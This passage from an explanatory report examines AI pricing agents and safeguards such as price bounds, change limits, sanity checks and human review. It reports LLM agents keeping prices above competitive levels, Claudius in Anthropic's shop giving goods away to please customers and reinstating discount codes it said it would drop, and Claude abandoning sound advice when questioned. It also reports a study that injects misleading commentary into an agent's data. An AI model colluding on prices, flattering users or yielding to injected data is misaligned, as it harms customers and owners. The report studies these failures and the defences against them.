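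Agents with the first ending consistently said yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The wording changed how the agents used this knowledge, not whether they had it. It could also cost their owners money, since an agent with the first ending charged more and earned less than a rival with the second.

A third version shows that an instruction's effect can be hard to predict from its meaning. It used the second ending but told the agent to prefer profit now to profit later. In theory this should lower prices, because an agent that cares less about the future has less to fear from a competitor's retaliation. The average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Mentioning the future at all may have drawn the agents' attention to it.

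Fish and colleagues also tested whether the notes influence the price, which the study of identical products in the previous section left open. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It chose substantially higher prices than before. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about 5 cents for agents with the first ending and 2.5 cents for those with the second.

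A shopkeeper who wants to avoid these problems will not learn much by asking the model about them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether its pricing help might lead to collusion with other sellers, it replied that it would not help anyone collude.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In those experiments the researchers gave the model the cost and the sales figures every round, but an agent running a real shop has to look for them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, mentioned in the previous section for its generosity, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The staff called the agent Claudius.

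According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a model called Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, order stock, keep notes, change the prices at the checkout and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. Claudius could therefore find out its costs and see what sold.

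An employee jokingly asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other people then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, and some were below what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell over the month, most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of cubes that were to be sold for less than it had paid.

Claudius also missed chances to make a profit. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells for $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a popular citrus fruit.

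Customers soon found they could bargain. Claudius handed out discount codes over the office chat, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some things away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. That amounted to cutting every price by a quarter, which would lose money on anything marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

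One price was too high. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. Since $3 is an ordinary price for a cold drink in San Francisco, an agent that knew only the usual price would have no reason to doubt it. But Claudius had read about the free fridge and did not act on it, just as it had read the $100 offer and did not act on that.

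### Why the mistakes mostly favoured customers

Claudius mostly charged too little, although its only stated purpose was profit. People who worry about profit-maximising AI agents usually imagine prices that are too high. Anthropic suggests several reasons for Claudius's low prices.

One reason is the way developers train these models. After the first phase of training on text, a second phase rewards answers that people are satisfied with. Anthropic speculates that this training as a helpful assistant made Claudius far too willing to grant requests. In a shop, the customer reads the answer and is usually satisfied by a lower price, while the owner, who would have preferred a refusal, is not in the conversation.

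More recent evidence also suggests that these models give up their prices too easily. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested how Claude and ChatGPT respond when a user suggests a price. The timing of the suggestion mattered most. After a single follow-up of "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its own recommendation for the suggested price, even an implausible one. ChatGPT changed its recommendations more cautiously. Claudius's customers had no reason to argue for higher prices, but a manager who hopes to sell a mug for $40 could persuade a model to raise its price in the same way.

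Eagerness to please does not explain everything Claudius did, though. It did not buy the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85. Yet it had readily found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk that another employee wanted.

The metal cubes suggest a second explanation, that Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. If it was guessing, its quotes should have been too high about as often as too low. But customers would accept the low quotes and ignore the high ones, so nearly all the losses would come from prices below cost, and even an unbiased agent would look generous to someone who judged it only by its sales. The same selection hurt Zillow as a buyer.

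Poor memory is the third explanation, and the return of the discount codes fits it best. Claudius agreed that the codes made little sense, announced a change and then carried on as before. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in the experiment. Half the runs failed in the GPT-4 test with erased notes, which shows that losing past conclusions can cause failures even when there are no customers to please.

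Anthropic did not vary these causes one at a time, so we can't tell from the shop how much each contributed. The cubes fit the second explanation best, while either of the others could account for the discounts. A fairly cheap experiment that changed one condition at a time would help separate them. If the same model ran the same shop without a chat channel and still priced cubes below cost, its eagerness to please could not be the main cause. Poor memory could be ruled out as the main cause if the discount codes still came back when the model kept a reliable record of its decisions. Anthropic expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the failures, and it later ran a second phase of the project with more of both.

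### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old, and GPT-4 is older. Later models can do more than recall prices and reason about them in words. Fish and colleagues list web search and the ability to run code among the advances since their first experiments. An agent with these tools can look up the current usual price and calculate a price from sales records, as an optimiser of a fitted demand model does.

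An agent that does its own calculations can also make that optimiser's mistakes. If it fits a constant-elasticity curve to the mug shop's two weeks of sales after an unlucky sale week, it will arrive at the same $85. General knowledge of mug prices could help it recognise that the result is suspect, but it might equally present the $85 with a confident explanation of the method. Neither Project Vend nor the experiments with GPT-4 tested which happens more often.

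In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller experiment with the first ending, this time using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices averaged $1.79, with a median of $1.72, still well above the competitive $1.47. Each seller earned an average of $27.19 a round, compared with $22.29 under ordinary competition and $33.75 at the joint maximum.

These averages do not fit a steady price, because each seller would have earned about $32.50 if both had charged $1.79 throughout. Prices must have varied a good deal, between the two sellers or from run to run, and the variation reduced their profits. GPT-4 had come closer to the joint maximum with the same instructions. The comparison is loose, because the agents' method of storing notes had also changed, but it provides no evidence that the newer model was better at finding the most profitable price. The researchers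 did not repeat the one-seller test, which would have measured this ability more directly. In a 2025 follow-up paper, they found the same tendency towards high prices, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

The simulated vending businesses in the previous section give some indirect evidence that agents have become better at avoiding prices below cost. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor well above the cost of the drinks, and Claude Opus 5's final balance would be hard to reach by selling stock at a loss. But a final balance reflects a whole year of decisions, so it could be high even if many individual prices were bad. The competitors were also other agents, which may bargain less inventively than people trying to get products for free.

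Newer models therefore probably make fewer of the mistakes that made Claudius fail, at least in simulation. Researchers have most recently documented other kinds of errors. Two agents can keep prices above the competitive level, which benefits their owners and harms customers, and an agent can abandon a sound price when someone questions it. Knowing more about what goods cost would not fix either problem. The GPT-4 agents already knew that lower prices sell more, and in the "Are you sure?" experiments, Claude had often recommended a more plausible price before it changed its answer.

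## What do price bounds and change limits prevent?

An owner can guard against absurd prices without knowing what causes them. If the mug shop forbids any price below $6 or above $15, its agent cannot charge $1 or $126, whether the cause is a wrong elasticity estimate, a competitor's runaway prices or a persuasive customer. But the agent can still lose a lot of money between $6 and $15, and some bounds depend on the same data that misled the agent.

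A price bound is a floor or ceiling on a price. The owner can set it in dollars or tie it to another number, such as ten per cent above cost or 1.5 times the cheapest rival's price. A change limit caps how far a price may move in one step, for example 15 per cent up or down. When an agent proposes a forbidden price, the software can substitute the nearest allowed price (called clipping), keep the old price, or take the product off sale.

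### The $15 mug

Suppose customers' true elasticity is 2.5 at every price, so the shop's best price is $10, which would make a profit of $400 a week. An agent that estimates an elasticity of 1 or less always charges the highest price allowed, which is $15 here. The shop then sells 36 mugs a week and makes a profit of $327, about 82 per cent of the maximum. Without a ceiling, an estimate of 1.05 led to a price of $126 and about 5 per cent of the maximum profit.

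The estimate doesn't have to be that low to have this effect. With an elasticity of 1.67, the pricing formula gives $15 as the best price. Any lower estimate gives a higher price, which the ceiling cuts back to $15. A shop with one week of sales at $10 and one at $9 would get an estimate of 1.67 or lower about one time in four.

The ceiling limits the loss but makes the fault harder to notice. A $126 mug would prompt somebody to check the demand model within a day. A $15 mug only looks a little expensive, and the price is the same whether the estimate is slightly wrong or nonsensical. If the agent refits its demand curve, it will find 36 buyers at $15 instead of the 67 predicted from an elasticity of 1, and correct its estimate. Otherwise the shop loses $73 a week indefinitely. The owner is more likely to notice if the software records the prices the agent proposed before clipping.

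A lower ceiling limits the loss further but may block a good price. The airport shop described earlier has an elasticity of 1.5, so its best price is $18. The table compares the profits of an ordinary shop whose agent is stuck at the ceiling and the airport shop whose agent has the correct elasticity.

| Ceiling | Ordinary shop, share of best profit | Airport shop, share of best profit |
|---|---|---|
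| $12 | 95% | 92% |
| $15 | 82% | 99% |
| $20 | 62% | 100% |
| $30 | 38% | 100% |

Even a $12 ceiling costs the airport shop only 8 per cent, much less than the ordinary shop loses when its ceiling is too high. These figures assume that elasticity is the same at every price. If demand follows the straight-line curve instead, nobody buys a mug above $14, and a shop with a $15 ceiling may sell nothing.

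A floor at cost gives limited protection because the shop can still earn nothing. On the straight-line demand curve, it sells 200 mugs a week at its cost of $6 and makes no profit. A floor of $8 would guarantee it $300 a week, but it would also stop the shop from clearing a storeroom of unreturnable mugs at $5.

Bounds can prevent some unacceptable prices too. If the hardware store had capped snow shovels at ten per cent above their normal price, its agent could not have charged $20 after the storm. A cap is less useful against two sellers who keep their prices high together. The $9.40 mug in the earlier example is below any ceiling its seller would think of setting. Agents may even settle at the ceiling, as four of Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents did.

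### Small steps add up

A percentage limit on each price change does little unless there is also a limit on how often the price may change. With a limit of 15 per cent a step, 17 increases can multiply a price by more than ten. This takes about four months if the price changes once a week, and somebody will probably notice, but just over four hours if it changes every 15 minutes.

The two prices for the fly book rose by about 26.8 per cent a day, so a 30 per cent daily limit would have allowed every increase on the way to $23.7 million. With a 15 per cent daily limit, the price would still have risen from bordeebook's corrected $135 to $2.2 million, but in about 70 days instead of 41.

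The same limit would have stretched profnath's correction, a single drop to $106.23, over about eleven weeks. A change limit therefore needs an exception for a person fixing a mistake.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, argues that price ceilings could have avoided extremes like the fly book's. It also describes smaller swings on Amazon early in the pandemic, when a five-pound bag of rice went from $10 to as high as $60 within two months. Shortages caused some of the rise, and competition between sellers' programs made it worse. A 15 per cent daily limit would have allowed the whole rise in 13 days. A $20 ceiling would have stopped it at $20, but would have done the same if the wholesale price of rice had tripled.

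Some owners might prefer to limit a price relative to its recent average. Suppose the mug's price may be at most 20 per cent above its average over the last four weeks. The average rises with the price, so an agent that always charges the maximum soon raises the price by nearly 8 per cent a week, which doubles it in a little over nine weeks.

Change limits can also conflict with other bounds. If the mug's supplier raises the cost from $6 to $14, a floor at cost requires a price of at least $14, but a 15 per cent change limit lets the price rise only from $10 to $11.50. The software can't satisfy both rules, so it follows whichever it applies last. If that is the change limit, the shop will sell below cost until the price reaches $14.

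### Bounds that rely on bad data

A bound based on another number can fail if that number is wrong. Suppose somebody enters the mug's cost as $0.60 instead of $6.00. With an elasticity of 2.5, the pricing formula recommends $1. A floor at cost doesn't help, because the same mistake lowers the floor to $0.60. The shop loses $1,625 a week at the $1 price, assuming the straight-line demand curve. A separately entered $6 floor would have prevented this.

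Bounds tied to rivals' prices fail in a similar way. If bordeebook had capped its price at 1.5 times profnath's, the cap would never have applied, because bordeebook always charged 1.27 times profnath's price, however high that was. A cap tied to the publisher's original price would have stopped the climb, since neither seller's program could change that price.

Stock exchanges have the most experience with bounds that follow the market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, and some shares sold for a penny. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, responded the next month with trial rules for pausing trade in individual stocks. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that in May 2012 the SEC approved a newer system called limit up-limit down, which sets a band around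 each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

The system faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after bad news about the Chinese economy. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that even before the market opened, the most heavily traded fund had fallen more than 5 per cent below Friday's close. That day the bands halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of assets and have shares that trade like a company's, so a fund's share price should stay close to the value of its assets. The halts did not keep every fund's price close to that value. Markets Media's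 *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said some had traded at sharp discounts to it.

One weakness was how the exchanges set the price at the centre of the band. If nobody traded a stock in the opening auction, they used the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share, but frightened buyers offer at most $20 and the lowest offer to sell is $41. The midpoint is $30.50, so a band of 20 per cent either side runs from $24.40 to $36.60. Nobody can then trade the fund at its real value of $40, and a buyer who tries to will push the price to the edge of the band and may trigger a pause.

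According to the SEC, the exchanges found that this midpoint was often skewed, and that most trading halts involved securities with no trade in the opening auction. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage of buyers and sellers also makes the midpoint unreliable. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding inconsistently. It is hard to say how many worse trades the bands prevented, because there is no record of how that morning would have gone without them.

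Shops could copy this system's pause. An exchange stops trading to give people time to find a better price, whereas a shop that clips a bad price keeps selling at the edge of its bounds. A shop that pauses loses some sales, but that usually costs less than selling all its stock at the wrong price.

### Bounds on a misled language model

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested price bounds based on correct data on an agent that received misleading information. Two language-model agents sold competing products for 300 rounds in a simulated market. Each unit cost $1 and the competitive price was $1.47, as in Fish and colleagues' experiments, but these agents also received the exact demand formula. Lee and Park then added misleading commentary about the market to one agent's data. The commentary contained no instructions, and the numbers in the data stayed the same.

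The safeguard combined a price floor at cost, a 15 per cent limit on price changes and an allowed price range of $1.00 to $2.50. Lee and Park stated these rules in the misled agent's prompt and also had a program clip any price that broke them. The program applied the change limit after the floor, which caused no problems because the cost never changed. In separate runs, they instead deleted the commentary before the agent could read it.

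The scores in the table measure the two sellers' average profit over the last 50 rounds, where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit if the sellers acted as one. Sellers who only break even score about −1.95. The table gives average scores when the commentary claimed demand was weak.

| Model | No commentary | Misleading commentary | Commentary, with bounds | Commentary deleted |
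|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | −1.89 | +0.36 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −1.70 | −0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.74 | −1.45 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.85 | −1.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | −1.52 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | −1.60 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | −1.09 | +0.59 |

With Gemma-9B, a small model from Google, the commentary led the sellers to lose almost as much as they would have earned under ordinary competition (−3.84). If both charged the same price, it would have been about 57 cents, close to the simulation's 50-cent minimum for everyone. Without that minimum, the losses could have been larger.

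The bounds raised Gemma-9B's score to −1.89, which stopped the losses but left the sellers with only about 3 per cent of the competitive profit. Only the misled seller had a floor, and a floor under one seller's price cannot restore the profit that both lose in a price war. The rival must also have been selling close to cost for average profit to be that low. In the runs without bounds, the rival's price moved by 83 to 99 per cent as much as the misled seller's, although the rival received no false information.

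The bounds helped most when the commentary had pushed prices far below cost. GPT-4o's prices had fallen only to around break-even, so the floor had little to correct, and the model's score rose from −1.88 to −1.60.

The commentary alone lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's profit to about 79 per cent of the competitive level, and adding the bounds lowered it further, to about 44 per cent. Clipping probably didn't cause the further drop, because the program could lower a price only if it was above $2.50 or had risen by more than 15 per cent in one round. The prompt's wording is a likelier cause. It described $1.00 as acceptable, which may have encouraged the model, already affected by the commentary, to charge that price. But this is a guess, because Lee and Park tested the prompt and the clipping only together.

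Bounds also changed prices when there was no misleading commentary. In a separate set of runs, they raised Gemma-9B's score from +0.43 to +0.90 and Qwen-7B's from −1.52 to +0.84, while Llama-8B's fell slightly, from +0.79 to +0.57. The increases would benefit the owners of the first two models, but their customers would pay close to the monopoly price. The models may have used the band as a guide to what to charge. If both sellers had charged $1.75, the middle of the band, they would have scored 0.82. An owner who wants a bound only to block extreme prices could leave it out of the prompt and enforce it on the output alone, though Lee and Park did not try this.

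Deleting the commentary led to higher profits than the bounds did for all seven models. Lee and Park say deletion also brought the four small models closer to their normal scores, but in their figures Qwen-7B moved further away. Deletion was easy in this experiment because the commentary had a fixed label and the demand formula made it worthless. A real agent might receive a true warning about falling demand in the same place, and its owner would want it to respond to that warning.

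The study has other limits. Each score is an average of only five runs, and most of the models are small or old. Demand never changed, and both sellers had the same costs. Lee and Park do not claim that anyone is misleading real pricing agents in this way. Doing so would require control over part of the information the agents receive. The results are better evidence that a price floor at cost can leave a seller with almost no profit than of how often this would happen.

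### Penny sales

A seller without price bounds has to rely on reversing bad sales afterwards. On the evening of 12 December 2014, sellers using RepricerExpress on Amazon's British site found their goods on sale for a penny each. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the incident lasted from seven to eight o'clock. The company behind the tool said it stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour but needed several more hours to restore the old ones.

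Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the prices to a self-reinforcing loop. RepricerExpress did not publish a detailed explanation at the time, saying only that a problem had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon. If sellers undercut each other by one per cent each round, a £10 product would have needed almost 700 rounds to reach a penny, which would be hard to complete in an hour. A fault that sent the penny price directly seems more likely.

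Amazon said it cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014), but the rest had already shipped. One video-game retailer told Channel 4 News that it had sent out goods worth £10,990.78. Fortune puts some sellers' losses at up to $30,000. One seller claimed to have lost stock worth £100,000 within two hours, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*.

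Fast delivery made the losses worse. Shmuli Goldberg of Feedvisor, which sells a competing tool, told EcommerceBytes that Amazon lets sellers cancel orders that have not shipped but honours those that have. Many sellers keep their stock in Amazon's warehouses and Amazon ships it for them, so most of their orders had probably left before they noticed the error. Sellers who posted their own goods had more time to cancel. Some buyers whose orders were cancelled left one-star reviews.

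Only a week earlier, Amazon had announced that from 14 January 2015 sellers could no longer opt out of all its rules for catching price errors. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked wrong under its own default rules. Where a seller sets the minimum matters as much as how high it is, because a fault in the repricing tool can bypass a minimum set only there. Amazon's check applies after the price has left the tool, so it would have caught a penny price whatever had gone wrong in the tool.

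### iPads for €15

In November 2025, the Italian electronics chain MediaWorld offered its loyalty-card holders a 13-inch iPad Air for €15 instead of €879. Customers paid, and some collected their iPads from a shop. Thubron reports in *A retailer sold iPad Airs for $17, now it wants them back* that the company emailed them 11 days later to say the price was clearly wrong. Customers could keep the iPad and pay the difference, less a €150 discount, or return it for a refund and a €20 voucher.

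MediaWorld blamed a technical error without explaining it, so a pricing agent may not have been involved. The company also hasn't said how many iPads it sold, according to heise online's *Italy*. Whatever the cause, a floor at half the usual price would have blocked the offer.

The company would have had a stronger position if it had noticed the error before handing over the goods. Tom's Hardware Italia's *iPad a 15€* explains that a price on an Italian online shop is usually only an invitation to make an offer. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and most shops' terms say that the shop accepts it when it confirms shipment. The automatic email acknowledging an order is not acceptance, so the shop can still refuse the order and return the money until it confirms shipment.

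After delivery, MediaWorld has to rely on the law of mistake. The Italian civil code lets a seller cancel a contract over an essential mistake that the buyer could have recognised with ordinary care. The consumer lawyer Massimiliano Dona argues that shoppers used to flash sales and Black Friday offers could take a €15 iPad for aggressive marketing rather than an obvious mistake. He also says MediaWorld's email has no legal force, so the company would have to take formal action against customers who ignored it. MediaWorld's terms for the iPad orders did not mention pricing errors.

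### 250 times the market price

When programs make a contract with each other, nobody looks at the price before the sale, so it is harder to say what either side should have recognised. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, had sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, whose own program placed most of the standing offers there.

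On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update them in that program, so it stopped placing new offers. Six days later, few offers were left. The exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and began buying ether for them at the best available price, however high.

B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the offers on the exchange. Its programmer had also given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when it found too few offers. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers paid roughly 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Even a ceiling on the forced purchases of 1 bitcoin per ether, 25 times the going rate, would have prevented all 13 trades.

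Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five appeal judges held Quoine liable, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Quoine's terms told users that a completed order was "irreversible". A risk warning on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge had found that the warning was not part of the contract, and the appeal judges agreed that no term gave Quoine the right to cancel.

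Quoine also argued that the customers had bought by mistake. The court reasoned that the programs had only done what they were programmed to do, so it asked what B2C2's programmer knew. The mistake would count if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found no such plan. The programmer had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and had not seriously expected anyone to pay it. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that the appeal court also considered what a programmer learns after writing the code, up to the moment of the sale. An owner who notices a program exploiting a mistake and leaves it running therefore takes a legal risk.

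This reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic: the same input always produces the same output. A language-model agent may give two different prices for the same data, and nobody programmed either price, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine.

The court also observed that the traders could have bargained for a right to review trades but had not. A seller can write such a right into its terms, as MediaWorld could have done for pricing errors. Without that right, the law of mistake helps most when a price is so strange that the buyer should have noticed, and even a loose bound would have stopped such a price. If MediaWorld's software had priced the iPad at €600, a floor at half the usual price would have allowed the sale, and the company would have had little hope of recovering the iPad.

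## What do sanity checks and human review catch, and what do they miss?

A sanity check is an automatic test that compares a recommended price, or the numbers behind it, with something else the seller knows. If the two are inconsistent, the software can block the price or hold it until a person has reviewed it. This means a sanity check can be stricter than a price bound, which has to be loose because it overrides the agent without human review. A shop that sometimes sells an €879 iPad for €600 cannot forbid that price, but it can have somebody confirm it. Each confirmation takes time, though, and helps only if the person decides better than the software did.

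### Five checks on a mug

Suppose the mug shop, which pays $6 a mug and normally charges $10, runs five checks on its agent.

- The margin check compares the price with the cost. It flags a margin below 20 per cent or above 60 per cent of the price. The usual margin is 40 per cent.
- The units check looks for slips such as a misplaced decimal point, the cost of a case of twelve entered as the cost of one mug, or a cost in the wrong currency. It flags a cost that has changed by a factor of about 10, 12 or 100, or by a familiar exchange rate.
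- The distance check flags a price more than 50 per cent above or below the last price or the price of similar mugs.
- The elasticity check flags an estimate that is negative, below 1.3 or above 5.
- The forecast check flags a mug whose first week of sales at a new price differs from the agent's forecast by more than 25 per cent.

The table applies them to five mistakes from earlier sections.

| Mistake | Price | Margin | Units | Distance | Elasticity | Forecast |
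|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody enters the cost as $0.60 | $1 | passes | flags | flags | passes | flags |
| The agent estimates an elasticity of 1.05 | $126 | flags | passes | flags | flags | flags |
| The agent credits a discount with sales that advertising brought in | $8.11 | passes | passes | passes | passes | flags |
| The agent settles on a wrong demand line | $12 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
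| The agent and a rival both keep prices high | $9.40 | passes | passes | passes | no estimate | passes |

The margin check misses a wrong cost because, under the constant-elasticity formula, the best margin as a share of the price is 1/*e*, whatever the cost. With an elasticity of 2.5, a $0.60 cost leads to the same 40 per cent margin as a $6 cost. For an agent that uses this formula, the margin check is therefore a second elasticity check. It is more useful for prices set in other ways, such as the penny prices on Amazon or the below-cost prices that Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, charged for metal cubes.

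The units check works best on large errors. If someone enters a cost in pounds as if it were in dollars, the number may be off by only a quarter or so, which could also happen when a supplier changes its price.

The errors that the distance check catches depend on which price it uses for comparison. The fly book would have passed a comparison with the previous day's price every day, but a comparison with the used copies would have flagged it long before it reached a million dollars. Comparisons with other sellers also flag some correct prices, such as the airport shop's $18 mug, which is 80 per cent above the usual price.

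A negative elasticity means that sales rose with the price, usually a sign that the data leave something out. If December had raised demand for mugs by 40 per cent instead of 20, the shop would have sold 105 at $11 and 100 at $10, and the estimate would have been −0.5. Milder confounding is harder to catch. If December had raised demand by only 10 per cent, the estimate would have been 2.0 and passed the sanity check. The agent would then have charged about $12, and the shop would have earned roughly a fifth less than it could have.

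These checks should run before any price bound, because a $15 ceiling would lower the $126 price to $15, which narrowly passes both the margin and distance checks.

Only the forecast check uses evidence from customers, so only it catches the advertising mistake, where the agent forecasts 224 sales at $8.11 and the shop sells 147. But the shop has to charge the price before it can run the check. Large errors show up quickly. If the true elasticity is 2.5, an agent that estimates 1.2 charges $36 and forecasts about 21 sales, and the shop sells four. An agent that estimates 2 charges $12 and forecasts 69 sales, and the shop sells 63. Weekly sales vary by about eight through chance alone, so the shop would need roughly two months to be fairly sure that this second forecast was wrong.

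A shop can also compare a forecast with past results before charging the price. This check would flag the agent with the $0.60 cost, which forecasts more than 31,000 sales a week for a shop that normally sells 100. It would also flag the software that priced beer for a Tokyo supermarket, which forecast a 361 per cent increase in profit.

The $12 and $9.40 prices pass every check because nothing in the shop's records shows that they are wrong. Price experiments could reveal the problem with the $12 price, but they might not reveal the problem with the $9.40 price, because that price may be very good for the shop.

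### A thousand flags a day

Suppose a large retailer's agent makes 100,000 price recommendations a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100, are badly wrong. A sanity check catches 95 per cent of the bad prices and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it flags 95 bad prices and 999 sound ones, or 1,094 in total, so only about 9 per cent of the flags are real errors. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each takes about 36 hours, a full day's work for four or five people.

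The retailer can change the threshold to flag fewer or more prices. The table shows the effect, assuming that the check scores each price by how odd it looks and that the scores of sound and bad prices follow two bell curves, far enough apart to produce the figures above.

| Share of sound prices flagged | Bad prices caught | Bad prices missed | Flags a day | Flags that are real errors | Review time |
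|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 70 | 86% | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 181 | 45% | 6 hours |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 1,094 | 9% | 36 hours |
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 5,094 | 2% | 170 hours |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds about 30 hours of review and catches 14 more errors, or roughly two hours per error. Raising it from 1 to 5 per cent adds 133 hours and catches four more, or about 33 hours per error. If review costs $30 an hour, each extra error costs about $65 to find in the first case and $1,000 in the second. A mug wrongly priced at $36 loses the shop $278 a week, so for losses of that size the 1 per cent threshold is worth paying for and the 5 per cent threshold probably isn't. Real scores are unlikely to follow neat bell curves, but each additional error generally costs more to find.

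The retailer could save time by reviewing the flags with the most money at stake first. Two minutes spent checking a product that sells 1,000 units a day can prevent a much larger loss than two minutes on one that sells once a month.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, but one software fault can corrupt many prices at once. If a fault corrupts 20,000 prices, the check flags about 19,000 of them, and reviewing those would take over 600 hours. Nobody has to review them one by one, though, because an unusually high number of flags is itself a warning. On ordinary days the count would nearly always be within about 70 of 1,094, so several thousand flags in one morning is a reason to stop the agent and look for a common cause.

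The assumption that reviewers recognise every real error they see is more doubtful. Approving every flagged price without looking is faster than checking, and is right 91 per cent of the time. If the team recognises 80 per cent of the bad prices and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones, it stops 76 errors and blocks 50 sound prices a day.

### Zara's clearance sales

Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, holds clearance sales at the end of each season, usually for 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, one manager decides each week which prices to cut. Zara developed software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but let managers overrule it. The company expected managers to follow the software's recommendations because their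 bonuses depended on revenue.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what the managers did in seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. Its main results come from the winter 2010 sale in 56 countries. Zara ran the shops itself in 34 of these countries, and other companies ran them as franchises under its name in the other 22.

| Manager's decision | Zara's own shops | Franchises |
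|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to a habit from before the software arrived, when managers cut a price if the stock seemed unlikely to sell out before the sale ended. But the prices that bring in the most revenue can leave some clothes unsold. For each additional week that the stock would take to run out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to overrule the software.

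Workload affected the two groups of managers differently. For each extra price to set within a group of products, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to overrule the software. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for that effect is weaker. An overworked reviewer may therefore fall back on old habits or approve more of the software's prices.

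The study explains why managers overruled the software, but it doesn't measure how much each decision cost. The 2008 trial is the main evidence that the recommendations were better, but some managers may have had information that the software lacked. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also mention a consumer electronics company whose experts, a year after it introduced stock-planning software, were overriding more than 80 per cent of the recommendations.

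Zara tried to get managers to follow the software's recommendations more often by changing what the screen displayed. In summer 2011 it added the measure of revenue that the software was maximising, with no clear effect. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. After that, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The increase was largest, at 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, while those who had followed it most began to follow it slightly less. Chance probably explains part of that contrast, because people with unusually high or low figures tend to be closer to average the next time.

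### Nine hotels

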